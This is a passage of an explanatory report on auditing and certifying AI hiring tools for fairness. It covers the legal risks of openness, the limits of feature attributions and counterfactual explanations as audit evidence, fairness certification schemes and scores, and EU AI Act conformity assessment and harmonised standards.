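### Does openness invite lawsuits?

A lawyer might advise the hospital to write less, because a rejected man could quote the sentence about eight fewer qualified men, and a rejected woman could point out that nobody looked for a better version. New York's employers have a similar reason to withhold audits with low impact ratios. The ICO accepts that a fairness explanation may lead someone to conclude that they were treated unfairly, and includes challenging a decision among the explanation's purposes.

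But staying silent would not remove the evidence. A court may order the hospital to hand over test results, logs and emails, which would show the same differences without the reasons for them. If the hospital then had to justify the tool, reasons recorded at the time would be more credible than reasons prepared for the case. Northpointe's silence did not prevent a public dispute either, and it let critics suspect the worst.

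This defence works only if the reasons are good. If the minutes showed that the hospital knew of a version with the same benefits and smaller drawbacks but ignored it, they would help the applicant who sued. Openness therefore probably reduces the legal risk for organisations that chose carefully and increases it for those that did not. There is little evidence about which effect is larger overall.

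The hospital can limit its risk by publishing the short explanation and giving the full record to auditors and regulators in confidence, as long as the public text does not hide a serious downside. Lawmakers can also make openness less risky, for example with a presumption of reasonable care like the one in Colorado's repealed law.

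## Can an auditor rely on explanations of a model as evidence?

Research on fairness mostly uses two kinds of explanation to show why a model, such as the hospital's screening tool, rejected a particular applicant.

A feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. If the average applicant scores 60 and a rejected woman scores 52, the attribution might give her experience +4 points, her qualifications +3 and her career break −15, which add up to the difference of −8. SHAP, a popular method, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. A counterfactual explanation instead identifies a change to the inputs that would have altered the result. For example, the tool might have shortlisted her if she had submitted the same CV without the career break.

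Auditors can use explanations of a model to find the input behind a disparity, identify proxies and choose cases for human review. All three uses can go wrong, even when the explanation is accurate.

### A model that ignores sex and still favours men

A simpler screening model might receive each applicant's sex and work history, give sex no weight, and shortlist everyone with an unbroken work history and no one else. If 80% of the men and 50% of the women have an unbroken history, the impact ratio is 0.625, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Yet the attribution for sex is zero for every applicant, and changing a woman's recorded sex never changes her result, so an auditor who checked only how the model uses sex would clear the model.

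The attribution for work history is more useful. With 600 men and 400 women, the model shortlists 68% of all applicants. An unbroken history therefore raises an applicant's result 32 percentage points above the average, and a broken one lowers it by 68 points. The auditor can average these figures by group:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 480 of 600 (80%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Average attribution for sex | 0 | 0 |
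| Average attribution for work history | +12 points | −18 points |

The difference between +12 and −18 is 30 points, which is the entire gap in selection rates. An auditor can use the explanation to find the cause only if they know which applicants are women.

Even the zero for sex depends on the method. In practice, SHAP often treats inputs as if they were unrelated, but the formula in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) takes their relationships into account. Under this formula, knowing that an applicant is a man raises his expected chance from 68% to 80%, so sex receives some of the credit, with +6 points for each man and −9 for each woman. That is half of the gap between men and women, and work history accounts for the other half. An auditor could then wrongly report that the model uses sex, so the auditor needs to know which version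 of SHAP produced the figures.

A model can also use sex and produce equal results. If the employer changed the rule to also shortlist 60% of the women with a career break, women's selection rate would rise to 80% and the impact ratio to 1.00. Sex would then have a non-zero attribution, and the rule might be unlawful because it uses sex. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that low importance for a protected trait is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes between groups.

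A survey by Deck and colleagues covers 175 articles and identifies seven common claims, including that explanations help people report unfairness, trace its sources or reduce it. Many of the articles either leave the kind of fairness unspecified or overstate what the methods can do. The survey also cites researchers who argue that fairness audits do not need explanations at all. That seems too strong, because an auditor who has found a gap still has to work out which input to investigate.

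A companion paper, *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness* (Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues, 2024), gives a more positive assessment. It lists eight fairness aims, from understanding the problem to monitoring long-term effects, and suggests how explanations could help with each. But it counts any information that helps people understand a system as an explanation, including ordinary statistics on data and outcomes, so attributions and counterfactuals would provide only some of these benefits. It also warns against treating explanations as "proofs" of fairness.

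### Finding a stand-in for a protected trait

The simplest way to look for a proxy is to take the inputs with the largest attributions and compare how common they are in each group. Sonna and Grastien (2025) propose a stricter test in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*. They find a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision, whatever the other inputs are, and then check which people those facts could describe.

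In Sonna and Grastien's example, which uses German credit data, the explanation for Yahya's good credit rating consists of five facts about him, including that he is single and wants a car loan. Sex is not one of the five, but the data include no single woman who wants a car loan, so the explanation can apply only to men. They count this as proxy discrimination.

The test depends on patterns in the data, which may not hold elsewhere, since single women do buy cars. It also counts a feature as a proxy only if the feature proves a person's sex. Of the 680 applicants with an unbroken work history, 71% are men, so the test would not count an unbroken history as a proxy, even though it produces an impact ratio of 0.625. The auditor still has to compare the groups to find partial proxies like this one.

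### Picking cases for human review

Reviewers can reconsider only a small share of rejections, so they need to know where to start. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes scoring each applicant twice, the second time with sex, race and age group set to those of the advantaged groups. The method flags a decision if the second score falls on the other side of the cut-off.

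Barach did not have access to real hiring software, so he trained stand-in models on two public data sets. One contains census records, with an income above $50,000 treated as a successful application, and the other contains COMPAS risk assessments of defendants. In a test on 14,653 census records, the method flagged 8.0% of decisions. About 130 decisions (0.9%) were rejections that the second score would have reversed. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest change in score would find 55% of these rejections, compared with 6% if reviewers chose cases by group membership. When a flagged decision was compared with an unflagged one, the flagged decision had the larger change in score about 96% of the time.

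These results are less impressive than they look because the same two scores determine both the ranking and the right answer. Anyone with both scores can list all 130 rejections without ranking anything. The results do not show that the method finds independently established discrimination.

Some of the census results are also hard to reconcile with the method as described. The other 7.1% of decisions changed from success to rejection. These were more than half of the successful applications, although giving people the advantaged groups' characteristics should rarely hurt them. The code may have used a different comparison from the one in the text. In another example, the second score raises a rejected woman from 28.1 to 66.3, but the itemised explanation accounts for only 21.5 points of the 38-point rise. The totals may differ because the explanation comes from a simpler model fitted to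 the real one.

Barach also reports that reversing every flagged decision in the census data raised women's impact ratio from 0.078 to only 0.449, because education and working hours also differ between men and women. The problem is extreme in the work-history model, where changing applicants' sex would flag nobody. If the auditor also treated a career break as a proxy for sex, the method would flag all 320 rejected applicants, 120 of them men. The auditor therefore has to decide which inputs are legitimate before the method can pick useful cases.

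### Do explanations help people notice unfairness?

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 350 people judged loan applicants with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university, which could act as a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

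Feature attributions helped participants notice the bias when they could see gender, but not when they could see only the university. In both cases, participants who saw attributions approved fewer women than those who did not. Some participants adopted the model's bias against women's colleges, and one wrote that an applicant from such a college "didn't go to a good college".

The researchers then warned participants that the model was biased, and told some of them which colleges mainly women attended. This led participants who saw universities and attributions to make fairer decisions than before. But their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who had received neither attributions nor warnings, so the warnings may only have undone the harm from the attributions.

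A newer study seems more encouraging. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to decide whether to grant parole. Participants decided alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart showing the AI's ethnic bias. The average gap between a participant's parole denial rates for Black and White candidates was 27 percentage points when deciding alone, 19 with advice, and 14 with advice and the chart.

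However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and a rate based on fewer decisions varies more by chance. Someone who tossed a coin for every decision would show average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points. These are close to the gaps in the study, which suggests that the unequal numbers of decisions could explain most of the improvement, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from an earlier simulation that they would not distort the results. The study also used simulated advice and charts. Participants found the system harder to use with the chart, and followed the AI's advice about as often as they did without the chart.

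Auditors have more training and time than these volunteers, but they face the same risk that a plausible explanation will make a biased decision look reasonable.

### Comparing explanations between groups

A model can give two groups equal results for different reasons, for example by penalising one group more heavily for debt and making up for it elsewhere. To detect this, Popoola and Sheppard propose a six-step workflow, based on a review of more than 300 publications:

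1. Measure whether outcomes differ between groups.
2. Compute attributions, and compare those of similar people in different groups.
3. Change only the protected trait, and check whether the explanation changes.
4. Compare how much rejected people in each group would have to change to succeed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on data from a later period.
6. Ask people from the affected groups to use the explanations, and test whether they understand them and know how to contest a decision.

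Software can carry out the first four steps. The last two, which Popoola and Sheppard recommend for high-stakes decisions, need later data and human participants.

The work-history model fails step 1. If the auditor uses the version of SHAP that treats inputs as unrelated, the model passes steps 2 and 3, because a man and a woman with the same history receive the same explanation. Step 4 helps little because nobody can undo a past career break. An auditor who skipped the outcome test because the explanations looked fair would miss the disparity. Popoola and Sheppard themselves conclude that explanations computed after training cannot certify that a model is fair.

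### Better evidence about the model

An explanation supplied by the audited organisation may misrepresent its model. The best safeguard is to give auditors direct access to the version in use, so that they can compute the explanations themselves.

Explanations can also be wrong when nobody intends to mislead. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes how a hiring model's explanation might be "limited leadership potential" when career gaps drove its decision. Auditors should treat a model's written reasons as a hypothesis and test them by changing the relevant input and rerunning the application.

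Auditors should also compare explanations with the model's actual outputs. Some methods explain a complex model by fitting a simpler one to it. If the simpler model reproduces 95% of the decisions on 1,000 applicants, it gets 50 wrong. If 400 of the applicants are women and all 50 errors are among them, the explanation is wrong for one woman in eight, so the auditor should report how often the two models agree for each group.

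Another option is to use a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. Deck and colleagues recount that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin prefers such models because a separate explanation of a complex model is never fully faithful to it. A readable model is easier to audit, but it is not necessarily fair. Anyone can read the work-history rule in a few seconds, but it still shortlists women at 0.625 times the men's rate.

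### What a cryptographic proof leaves unproved

Vendors often refuse to give auditors direct access to their models, to protect trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof can help because it shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital seal that keeps the vendor from swapping the model unnoticed. It then produces a proof that the sealed model has a stated property, and an auditor can verify this proof without seeing the model.

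Existing systems prove different properties. *FairProof* (2024) gives a certificate for each query, such as one person's application, stating how fair the model is at that point under a chosen metric. It also proves that the same model made every prediction. OATH, the system in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), certifies that a model satisfies a fairness metric on a data set that the vendor has also sealed. *FairZK* (2025) calculates fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, without relying on a specific data set. It took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters.

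With such a proof, the auditor no longer has to trust the vendor's arithmetic. But the proof does not show that the data used resemble the people who apply. If the vendor of the work-history model used records from a region where 80% of men and 70% of women have unbroken histories, it could correctly prove an impact ratio of 0.875 even though the ratio among this employer's applicants is 0.625.

A proof about a sealed model also does not show that the employer uses that model, unless each live result comes with its own proof, as in FairProof. Even then, the software that extracts work histories from CVs may make mistakes, and recruiters may treat shortlisted candidates unequally. A proof cannot establish that the organisation chose the right metric and tolerated gap, or that no less discriminatory model was available.

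### Which audit questions can explanations answer?

An auditor can rely on explanations alone only for questions about how a model uses its inputs, and only if the auditor obtained them by rerunning the version in use. For questions about groups of people, the auditor also needs data on those people. Explanations cannot establish whether the organisation chose the right standard or followed its own process.

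| Audit question | Can an explanation answer it? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Would the result change if only this applicant's recorded sex changed? | Yes, alone | None |
| Would the model have shortlisted her without the career break? | Yes, alone | None |
| Which input produces the gap between men and women? | With other evidence | Applicants' sex and results |
| Is that input a proxy for sex? | With other evidence | How common it is in each group, and whether the job requires it |
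| Which rejections should people review first? | With other evidence | A reasoned list of inputs that should not count |
| Do men and women have similar selection rates? | No | Records of real outcomes |
| Does the employer use the version it approved? | No | Approvals, version numbers and logs |
| Is the remaining gap acceptable and lawful? | No | The reasons for the standard, the law, and a search for alternatives |

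## What do certification and accreditation vouch for?

Most buyers of a CV-screening tool cannot run an auditor's tests. They may have no statistician, no access to the model and no records of how it treated applicants elsewhere, so they ask the vendor for a certificate. A certificate also saves each buyer from repeating the same examination. How far a buyer can rely on it depends on what the certifier examined, which requirements the certifier applied, and whether anyone checks the certifier's work.

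### From the standard to the certificate

A standard sets the requirements, and a scheme adds the rules for applying them, such as what evidence the certifier must collect, how long a certificate lasts and how the holder may advertise it. A certification body examines the vendor or its tool and issues the certificate. An accreditation body examines the certification body by reviewing its files, watching its auditors at work and looking for conflicts of interest.

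Two schemes can apply the same standard and reach different results. Suppose a standard requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8. A scheme that demands records of real applicants would fail version A of the hiring tool, whose ratio is 0.70. A scheme that also accepts artificial test data, as New York's audit rules do, might pass it.

The vendor usually chooses and pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. Accreditation partly counters this, because a certifier that loses its accreditation will probably lose clients too. But accreditation covers only named activities, so a certifier accredited for quality management in factories may have no accreditation for AI. Certifiers can also issue certificates without any accreditation. A buyer should therefore check which body, if any, accredited the certifier, and whether the accreditation covers the standard in question.

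### Management systems, products and people

Certifiers follow different international standards depending on what they certify. A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run part of its work.

| Object of the certificate | Standard for the certifier | What it could establish about the hiring tool | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | The vendor has procedures for assessing the tool's effects on people, and follows them | How large the gap between men and women is |
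| Product, process or service | ISO/IEC 17065 | Version B had an impact ratio above 0.8 on a stated set of applications | How later versions work, or how the tool treats another employer's applicants |
| Person | ISO/IEC 17024 | The vendor's fairness specialist passed an examination on metrics and the law | Whether the specialist did good work on this tool |

Only the product certificate would depend on the tool's measured results. ISO/IEC 17065 also covers processes, so a certifier could in principle certify the vendor's fairness process, if someone first wrote requirements specific enough that a vendor could fail them. A requirement to record, before launch, each metric the vendor calculated and its reason for rejecting any of them would be specific enough, but a requirement to consider several metrics would not.

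### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier examines

The best-known AI certificate, for ISO/IEC 42001, covers an organisation's management system. The standard, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, assess how its systems affect individuals and society, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, documentation and information for users. The organisation decides which controls it needs and justifies leaving out the others. Another annex lists fairness as an objective an organisation might set, but the standard contains no fairness metric and no maximum gap between groups.

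A certifier first reads the organisation's documents to see whether the management system is ready for examination. It then interviews staff and samples records to check whether staff follow the system in practice. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year. The certifier withholds the certificate until the organisation has corrected any serious failures to meet a requirement, but it can accept a plan to correct minor ones later.

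ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for these certifiers to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Audit teams must understand how AI systems work, what risks they pose to people and how organisations assess those risks. Certifiers must also allow enough time for the audit. An auditor who knew only ordinary quality management might accept a bias test without noticing that it used the wrong applicants. ISO/IEC 42006 makes this mistake less likely, but it does not add a fairness limit for the vendor.

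Bodies such as ANAB in the US and the Dutch Accreditation Council accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 that it had received a certificate for several of its AI services. Anthropic announced one in January 2025 from Schellman, a certifier accredited by ANAB.

### How a valid certificate can coexist with a large gap

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and sells version A. Its policy limits the gap in precision to five percentage points, and version A meets that limit. The vendor's impact assessment records the impact ratio of 0.70 and a named manager's reasons for accepting it. The certifier could find that the vendor meets every requirement, because the vendor set an objective, measured the result, considered the effects and assigned responsibility. The certificate would be valid even if the manager's choice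 was bad or unlawful.

The certifier may also never look at the tool. If the vendor has 20 AI systems and the certifier samples records from four at random, it has an 80% chance of missing the hiring tool. The vendor can limit the certificate's scope to some of its products or offices, so a buyer who sees the logo still needs to read the scope. And the vendor's certificate does not cover the employer's use of the tool.

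The certificate is still useful to a buyer. Boufaied and colleagues found that some organisations keep no record of their fairness requirements. A certified vendor, however, should at least have an impact assessment and the name of the person responsible for it, and a buyer can ask for both.

### Turning fairness into a score

A certificate could say more about the tool itself if the certifier measured its results and compared them with a pass mark. Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, propose a procedure for doing this. The certifier first lists the protected traits, identifies the advantaged and disadvantaged group for each, and sets a tolerance. It then calculates several fairness metrics and combines them into a Bias Index for each trait:

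Bias Index = √[sum of (metric − ideal value)² ÷ number of metrics]

The ideal value is 0 for a difference between groups and 1 for a ratio. The Fairness Score combines the indexes of all the traits:

Fairness Score = 1 − √[sum of (Bias Index)² ÷ number of traits]

A perfectly fair system would score 1. Agarwal and colleagues treat a score of 0.9 or more as fair, although they say the tolerance may vary with how the system is used.

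Two of the five metrics compare the groups' shares of favourable labels in the training data, one as a difference and the other as a ratio. The other three compare the model's predictions across groups, using the difference in true positive rates, the difference in false positive rates, and the average of the two. If the developer withholds the training data, the certifier skips the first two metrics and says so on the certificate. Certifiers may also substitute other metrics they consider appropriate.

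That freedom can determine the result. The table shows the hiring tool's scores, first using the three prediction metrics alone and then adding the difference and ratio of selection rates. It gives differences as absolute values.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in true positive rates | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| Difference in false positive rates | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Average of the two | 0.050 | 0.003 |
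| **Fairness Score from these three** | **0.95** | **1.00** |
| Difference in selection rates | 0.090 | 0.035 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.70 | 0.875 |
| **Fairness Score from all five** | **0.85** | **0.94** |

Both versions pass comfortably on the three prediction metrics, but version A fails when selection rates are included. Its calculation is then 1 − √[(3 × 0.05² + 0.09² + 0.30²) ÷ 5], and the squared 0.30, which comes from the ratio, makes up about 85% of the sum inside the square root. A certifier could therefore call version A fair or unfair, depending on which metrics it used, without making an arithmetic mistake.

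The researchers' own results raise a further problem, because a model that would have earned a certificate treated men and women less equally, on two measures, than one that failed. They trained a model on the German credit data, then balanced the data between men and women and trained a new model. The score rose from 0.896 to 0.914, which turned a fail into a pass. The rise came from the two training-data metrics, which balancing the data had set to their ideal values. Calculated from the three prediction metrics alone, the score falls from 0.896 to 0.888. The gap in true positive rates widened from 0.068 to 0.089, and the gap in false positive rates from 0.133 to 0.167.

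Averaging can also hide a problem with one trait. If a system has a Bias Index of 0 for three traits and 0.19 for a fourth, its Fairness Score is 0.905, and it passes even though the fourth index is almost twice the limit of 0.1 for a single trait. The certifier should report each index, and preferably the metrics behind it.

Agarwal and colleagues did not apply their own pass mark strictly. A model trained on health insurance data scored 0.888, below their limit, but they reported no significant bias by sex, apparently because only the ratio in the training data was far from ideal. That judgement may have been sensible, but a score that needs such judgement cannot establish by itself whether a model is fair. They also acknowledge that someone could manipulate the result by choosing which traits to treat as protected or which groups to treat as advantaged.

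### Schemes aimed at fairness

Avinash Agarwal works at India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body that sets telecom standards. In 2023 the centre published a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. An assessor following it estimates the risk of bias, sets thresholds for the chosen metrics and then tests the system. Because the thresholds depend on how the system is used, two systems with the same rating may have met different thresholds.

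A certifier who only tests results also learns little about how the developer made its choices. In *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment*, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022) argue that a single standard procedure for every AI system may not be feasible, and they divide a system's life into seven layers, each with its own checks. The first layer's checklist covers which fairness technique is appropriate and why, and how the developers decided the tolerance limits. The sixth layer is an independent audit. An auditor who had the answers from the first layer could ask why the vendor of version A chose precision instead of selection rates.

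IEEE's CertifAIEd programme has criteria for accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias. It certifies products and people. The City of Vienna received its certification mark in 2021. A buyer who sees the mark still needs the assessment behind it, because a hiring tool can do well on privacy and still shortlist qualified women and men at different rates.

### What experts would put into a certificate

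For systems that process language, such as CV screeners and chatbots, certifiers have even less to go on. Freiberger and Buchmann (2024), in *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, interviewed 14 experts about what a fairness certificate for such systems should cover. Twelve worked in industry and two in research. From the transcripts they derived six main criteria, with 18 sub-criteria:

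- the certification process itself, including what the certifier means by fairness;
- governance, including transparency and who is responsible for fairness;
- planning, including the intended use and the people affected;
- data, from collection and labelling to storage;
- modelling and evaluation;
- operation, including monitoring and users' feedback.

All 14 experts discussed how to assess data and evaluate the model, but only three discussed whether the developer had set fairness targets in the project's requirements. A certificate based on the topics they discussed most often could therefore include many tests without establishing what the developer was trying to achieve.

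The experts also disagreed about what fairness means. Five described it in terms of counterfactual fairness, four conditional statistical parity and six inclusiveness, with some naming more than one. Nine said it depends on the use. Three suggested certifying individuals instead of processes, and four warned against a scheme that would disadvantage small companies. Eight wanted the assessment to be as comprehensive as possible, which conflicts with that warning because a small vendor would struggle to pay for an assessment covering all 18 sub-criteria.

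Freiberger and Buchmann did not design or test a certification process, and they say that more interviews might have produced further criteria. Their list of criteria is a good starting point for a scheme, but a certifier would still need to decide what counts as meeting each one.

### Which systems need an outside assessor in the EU

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market or into service. Providers of most stand-alone systems do this assessment themselves. Where the law requires an outside assessor, it is usually a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products under EU law.

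| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, education, credit and public benefits | The provider |
| High-risk biometric systems, such as some that identify people by their faces | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications for the technical requirements; otherwise a notified body |
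| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

The vendor can therefore assess its own hiring tool. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. The marking would then rest entirely on a first-party check, though a hospital might mistake it for independent approval. The vendor can still pay for outside certification, and a buyer can require it in the contract.

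One argument for this arrangement is that designating and training enough notified bodies for every hiring and credit tool would take years and raise costs, particularly for small vendors, while regulators can still investigate a product once it is on sale. But a regulator may learn of a disparity only after the tool has rejected thousands of people, and the vendor has a financial interest in judging its own tool favourably.

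### What a harmonised standard changes

The Act describes its requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The European Commission asks European standards organisations to write a standard, reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, as it explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then bear the burden of disproving compliance.

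CEN and CENELEC are writing the AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. The first to be ready was EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission cited it.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as a clearer route to compliance with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because its purpose and its definition of "risk" differ fundamentally from the Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include threats to the organisation's own goals, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A vendor could therefore treat damage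 to its reputation as its main risk under ISO/IEC 42001, but under the Act it would have to start with harm to rejected applicants.

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) includes part of the October 2025 draft of EN 18286. In that draft, "quality" can mean compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, and the provider must address risks to fundamental rights. An annex describes how to consult people about those rights, but it is informative, meaning it sets no requirements.

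For the hiring tool, following EN 18286 would give the vendor a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, and not a presumption that its training data or results meet the Act's other requirements. Following it also doesn't help a provider of biometric systems avoid a notified body, because that depends on standards for the technical requirements. The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems start in December 2027, which leaves about a year to finish those standards.

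The standard most relevant to fairness, prEN 18283, is still a draft. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards institute, lists the draft's date as November 2026. The draft sets out concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, whether it comes from data or design choices. Because the Commission has not cited it, following it creates no presumption of compliance.

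The draft's scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". The scope has to refer in some way to what the system is meant to do, since a hiring tool is supposed to favour qualified applicants. But if a vendor's specification said only that precision must be similar for women and men, version A's gap in selection rates might not count as unwanted. It therefore matters a great deal whether the final requirements let vendors use their own specifications to exclude disparities in this way.

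### Can fairness be certified at all?

Know-Center, an Austrian AI research centre, argues in a white paper that nobody can certify an application as "fair" in general. Definitions of fairness conflict, vary between cultures and change over time. Certifiers using different definitions could call two different versions of an application fair, and a buyer who saw only that word on the certificates could not choose between them.

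Know-Center's approach is to certify an application as fair under a stated definition. The developer defines fairness for the intended use. The certifier reviews whether the definition makes sense and leaves out any serious harm, then tests the application against it. The final report explains the definition in plain language. For version B, the report might include the impact ratio and true positive rates on one hospital's applications, the lower precision for women, the cut-off score and an expiry date.

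This reply is logically sound, since a certifier can check each of those statements. But a vendor could still shorten the report to "certified fair" in an advertisement, much as some companies presented New York's audits as proof that their tools were fair. A scheme could forbid the short version and withdraw the certificate from vendors who use it. The expiry date also needs to be realistic, because the applicants may change well before a year has passed.

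The EU's highest court decides discrimination cases by looking at their context, with no consistent statistical test, according to research by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) that Know-Center cites. A certifier therefore cannot promise that a tool with a given ratio is lawful, only that the ratio is correct. That assurance would still save a court or regulator some work.

Others would certify the process but not its results. This avoids choosing one metric for everybody, which fits Curto and Comim's approach. But as with ISO/IEC 42001, applicants couldn't learn from the certificate whether the tool's results are fair. Evidence of both the process and the results would be more useful, because it would show why the vendor chose its standard and whether the tool meets it.

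### May standards bodies settle questions of rights?

Deciding how large a gap between groups to tolerate partly means deciding whose chances matter and how much. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that large companies dominate the writing of AI standards and that the public cannot see who takes part. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and make minutes and working documents public.

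The European Commission replied that the work needs technical expertise and that industry, as the main user of the standards, has a central role. It also cited a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because the Commission holds no official statistics on participation, the committee's membership list does not show professional affiliations, and "independent" experts could include consultants who work for industry. A count of members also does not measure influence. The European Trade Union Confederation takes an active part in JTC 21, but the EU gives it an average of only €366,000 a year for its work on all standards.

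Defenders have better arguments about what happens after the drafting. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and can write its own specifications if the standard falls short. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after the Commission cites it. The presumption of compliance can be rebutted, so a rejected applicant can still claim discrimination. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, helped write EN 18286 and welcomed it, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

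The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted part of each side's case. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she called the transparency questions significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

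Her decision concerns how the Commission supervises the work and does not settle who should choose how large a gap to tolerate. That choice is awkward under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, which favours a fixed number. But it should also avoid interpreting the law, and setting a number such as 0.8 would in practice mean interpreting what EU equality law tolerates. If the committee sets the number, unelected experts decide a question of rights; otherwise the decision falls to the vendor, which has a commercial interest in the answer.

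A standard can be useful without setting a limit on the gap between groups' selection rates. It can specify how to calculate those rates, how to handle applicants whose sex is unknown, which groups to report and what a vendor must disclose about its own limit. Technical experts are well placed to settle these questions, and agreement on them would make vendors' results comparable. Legislators or equality regulators could set a limit where they think one is needed, and courts could continue to decide whether a particular gap is justified.

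## How can the records of a fairness process be used in audits and certification?

A hospital that has chosen version B may have to defend the choice to several assessors. EU law requires a self-assessment, a certifier may audit the hospital's management system, and an employer that uses the same tool in New York or Colorado has further rules to meet. The hospital need not start from nothing each time, because its fairness process has already produced five records:

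- the impact assessment, which describes whom the tool may harm and what the hospital will do about it;
- the explained decision, which gives the reasons for choosing version B over version A;
- the results of the test on 1,000 applications;
- the personnel director's approval of 3 March;
- the monitoring log, which lists the version used and the result for each applicant.

To see how EU law applies to these records, suppose that the hospital bought version A and its own developers turned it into version B. Suppose also that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which start in December 2027, already apply. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so the hospital could be both provider and deployer.

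### Where each record fits

In the table, "required" means the rule calls for the information in the record, though not necessarily in that form. "Accepted" means the record is one way to show that the hospital meets a requirement. "Useful" means the rule does not call for the record, but an assessor would learn something from it.

| Rule | Impact assessment | Explained decision | Test results | Approval | Monitoring log |
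|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10: data governance | Useful | Useful | Accepted | No role | Useful |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | Accepted | Required | Required | Useful | Useful |
| AI Act, Article 17: quality management | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| AI Act, Article 72: monitoring after launch | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful | Required |
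| ISO/IEC 42001: impact assessment and documentation | Required | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| New York: published audit summary | No role | No role | Accepted if there is too little real data | Useful | Required if it holds enough data |
| Colorado: notices after adverse outcomes | No role | Useful | No role | No role | Accepted |

The explained decision fits best under Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation. A provider must describe its main design choices and the reasons for them, including its assumptions about the groups of people concerned. It must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system, include dated and signed test reports, and name the metrics it used to measure potentially discriminatory effects. A deployer can leave the discrimination metrics out of its fundamental rights impact assessment. However, Annex IV does not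 require the provider to state the largest gap it would accept, and the public has no right to see the documentation.

Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. Version B's test results show that the correction changed the tool's output, but they don't show what was wrong with the training data. The hospital needs a sixth record describing those problems, and the vendor of version A may hold most of the information.

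Article 17 requires procedures, so each of the five records is only a sample showing that the hospital follows them. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The article does not specify selection rates by sex, and the hospital can calculate them from a log of versions and results only if it can link each entry to the applicant's sex.

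ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment in its main text, but most of its requirements for design documents, testing and event logs are controls that an organisation may leave out if it justifies doing so. In New York, an independent auditor has to produce the published figures, so the developers' own calculations don't meet the requirement.

### What Colorado will require after a rejection

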